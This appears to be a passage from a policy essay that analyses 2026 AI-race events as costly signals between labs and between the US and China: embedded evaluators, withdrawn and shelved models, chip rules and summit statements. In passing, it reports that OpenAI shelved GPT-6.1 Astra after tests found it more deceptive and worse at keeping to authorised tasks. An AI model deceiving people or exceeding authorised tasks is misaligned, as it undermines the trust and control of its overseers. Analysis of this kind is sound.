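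This exchange came closer than any other event of 2026 to Osgood's plan of announced concessions. One side took a step that did not depend on a response and invited others to follow, and a rival did. The step carries some risk, since evaluators may find embarrassing failures or leak secrets, so it would appeal less to a company with something to hide.

But evaluators can only check a company against what it has promised. A company that has not promised to slow down can let them in and keep racing without breaking its word. Karpf makes a related objection to Amodei's comparison with banking, where supervisors also work inside the firms they watch. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, which a body like METR can't do.

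Embedded evaluators might be more useful for a joint stop than for pacing. An evaluator with a badge and a company laptop could find out whether staff were still running a model after its public service had closed. This would reassure a rival only if the operator let the evaluators share their findings with the rival, and the rival trusted them. A Chinese company might not trust an American non-profit that works inside an American company.

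### A withdrawn model and a shelved one

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026 only because the June export-control order forced it to. The US government intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay leading models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

A trustworthy company and an exploiting one would both have obeyed the order, so a rival that saw a 40 per cent chance that Anthropic was trustworthy should have kept that estimate afterwards. Anthropic's eagerness to restore the models is hardly more informative, because the order left competitors' systems running and a trustworthy company would also dislike stopping alone. The episode is better evidence about the government, and Trump boasted in September of his "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". That power would matter to China if the two governments negotiated a joint stop, since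 a promise from Washington is more credible if Washington can make companies keep it.

OpenAI acted voluntarily. In August it said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns. It then cancelled the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model had fallen short in tests of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had found it was more deceptive and worse at keeping to authorised tasks.

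Shelving a finished model costs revenue, and competitors were free to release theirs. How much a rival should learn from the decision depends on why it thinks a company would make it. Suppose the rival again starts with a 40 per cent estimate that the company is trustworthy, and expects a trustworthy company to shelve such a model 60 per cent of the time. If an exploiting company would do so only 30 per cent of the time, the estimate rises to 57 per cent. But an exploiting company also has reason to fear lawsuits and angry customers if its model deceives people. If it would shelve the model 50 per cent of the time, the estimate rises only to 44 per cent.

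The gap was also short, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and OpenAI's older models had stayed in service throughout. Rivals could see that GPT-6.1 had not gone on sale, but not whether OpenAI's own researchers were using it. The shelving is therefore fair evidence that OpenAI will sometimes lose money to avoid releasing a model it considers unsafe, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would follow a rival in switching off a model that had passed its tests.

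In Anthropic's next announcement, in November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements, including independent testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them. If a company keeps to a limit before the law requires it, it gives up something its rivals keep, so this could become a stronger signal than the evaluators. The signal's value depends on whether the limit ever makes Anthropic do less than it otherwise would. Amodei says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, thinks that it sometimes does and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice. Rivals would also have trouble telling these cases apart.

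### What the two governments did

The White House issued an Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, two weeks after Trump ridiculed the idea of guardrails. Amodei writes that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He was still asking for legislation on the subject in November, which suggests he did not think the accord was enough.

Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that, after a summit between Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, planned for 24 September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel through which the two governments could report AI incidents. The channel resembles the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. Two governments that each hoped to win the AI race would still want one, because neither gains if the other mistakes an accident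 for an attack. The channel is therefore poor evidence that either wants to stop, but it could prevent a misunderstanding that leads one side to switch its system back on.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, while the Chinese account said that AI should remain "always under human control". The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. A promise that appears only in one side's spoken account is easy to deny, and neither government has said what it would count as a breach.

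The United States sent a different message with a new rule on chips. Trump was travelling to China on 18 November, according to *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026). The next day, the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, November 2026). Amodei had asked in September for action on this kind of remote access. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese company Moonshot expects to take twice as long between major models if it loses such access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026).

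Officials may have set the rule's date without thinking about the summit, but a Chinese official could not know that or tell whether the rule was permanent. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy in early December as divided between making deals with China and firmly enforcing the controls, and considers a middle path more likely than either.

The table applies the tests for a costly signal to these events.

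| Act | Cost to the side that took it | What a rival could see | Could an exploiting side do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing Amodei's essay | Very low | Words only | Easily |
| Admitting evaluators | Some risk to secrets and reputation | Their presence, and whatever they may report | Yes, if it has not promised to slow down |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost sales until a successor was ready | No public release, but not internal use | Yes, to avoid a scandal |
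| Withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under orders | High, but not chosen | Loss of the public service | Both types had to obey |
| White House accord | Low | A published text | Easily |
| US-China incident channel | Low | Whether the other side answers | Easily |
| Shenzhen statements | Very low | Accounts that differ | Easily |
| November chip rule | Lost sales for American firms | A published rule | Yes, since it restrains the rival |

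### Mistaken distrust or real rivalry?

The rivals may want similar things and wrongly doubt each other, or each may want to be ahead and understand the other correctly. Most of the evidence fits both readings, because even a trustworthy actor that expects its rivals to race will race too, ask for rules that bind everyone, and try to keep a dangerous rival weak.

The case for mistaken distrust is stronger among the American companies. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no company could risk slowing down alone. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also calls the situation a kind of prisoner's dilemma, and says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But such an assurance would be useless in a true prisoner's dilemma.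 If Martin is right about what the companies want, they are in an assurance game.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 also counts against Ma's prediction, made less than two weeks earlier, that no company would really slow down. A company that cared only about its position would have found the decision harder, though this doesn't refute the claim that companies would like to run alone. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic's evaluators is weaker evidence of the same kind.

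Distrust among a few executives should have been easy to solve, so it was probably not the whole problem. In April, Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who all say that AI could be catastrophic, could not simply agree among themselves. In September all four publicly agreed on the direction, but two months later Amodei was still offering an early outline of a law to pace development. Legal obstacles may explain part of the delay, and so may pressure from investors, since AI shares fell in the days after the essay. Fear of China may explain more of it. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down.

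Rivalry between the two countries explains some things that mistaken distrust can't. A side that feared only exploitation would not need a lead once the other had verifiably slowed. But Amodei counts keeping the American lead among the merits of pacing, and Trump spoke of staying ahead of China as a goal in itself. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI so they can shape the rules for everyone. Someone who holds that view has a reason to stay ahead even if China could be fully trusted to stop.

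Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. China could refuse such terms without wanting to run alone. Suppose it values an open race at 1, pacing on equal terms at 4, and pacing as the permanent runner-up at 0.5. It would accept equal terms but reject permanent second place. An American who saw only the rejection might conclude that China wanted to race, even though it would have accepted a fairer offer.

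Salib proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development through trade to bring it to a mutual deal. The November chip rule could serve that purpose if the United States offered to relax it in exchange for a slower Chinese pace that inspectors could confirm. A government that wanted to stay ahead whatever the consequences would be unwilling to make that offer, so China would learn more about American intentions from it than from another endorsement of a slower pace. The United States would also learn from China's answer, because China could no longer blame the chip controls if it refused equal terms.
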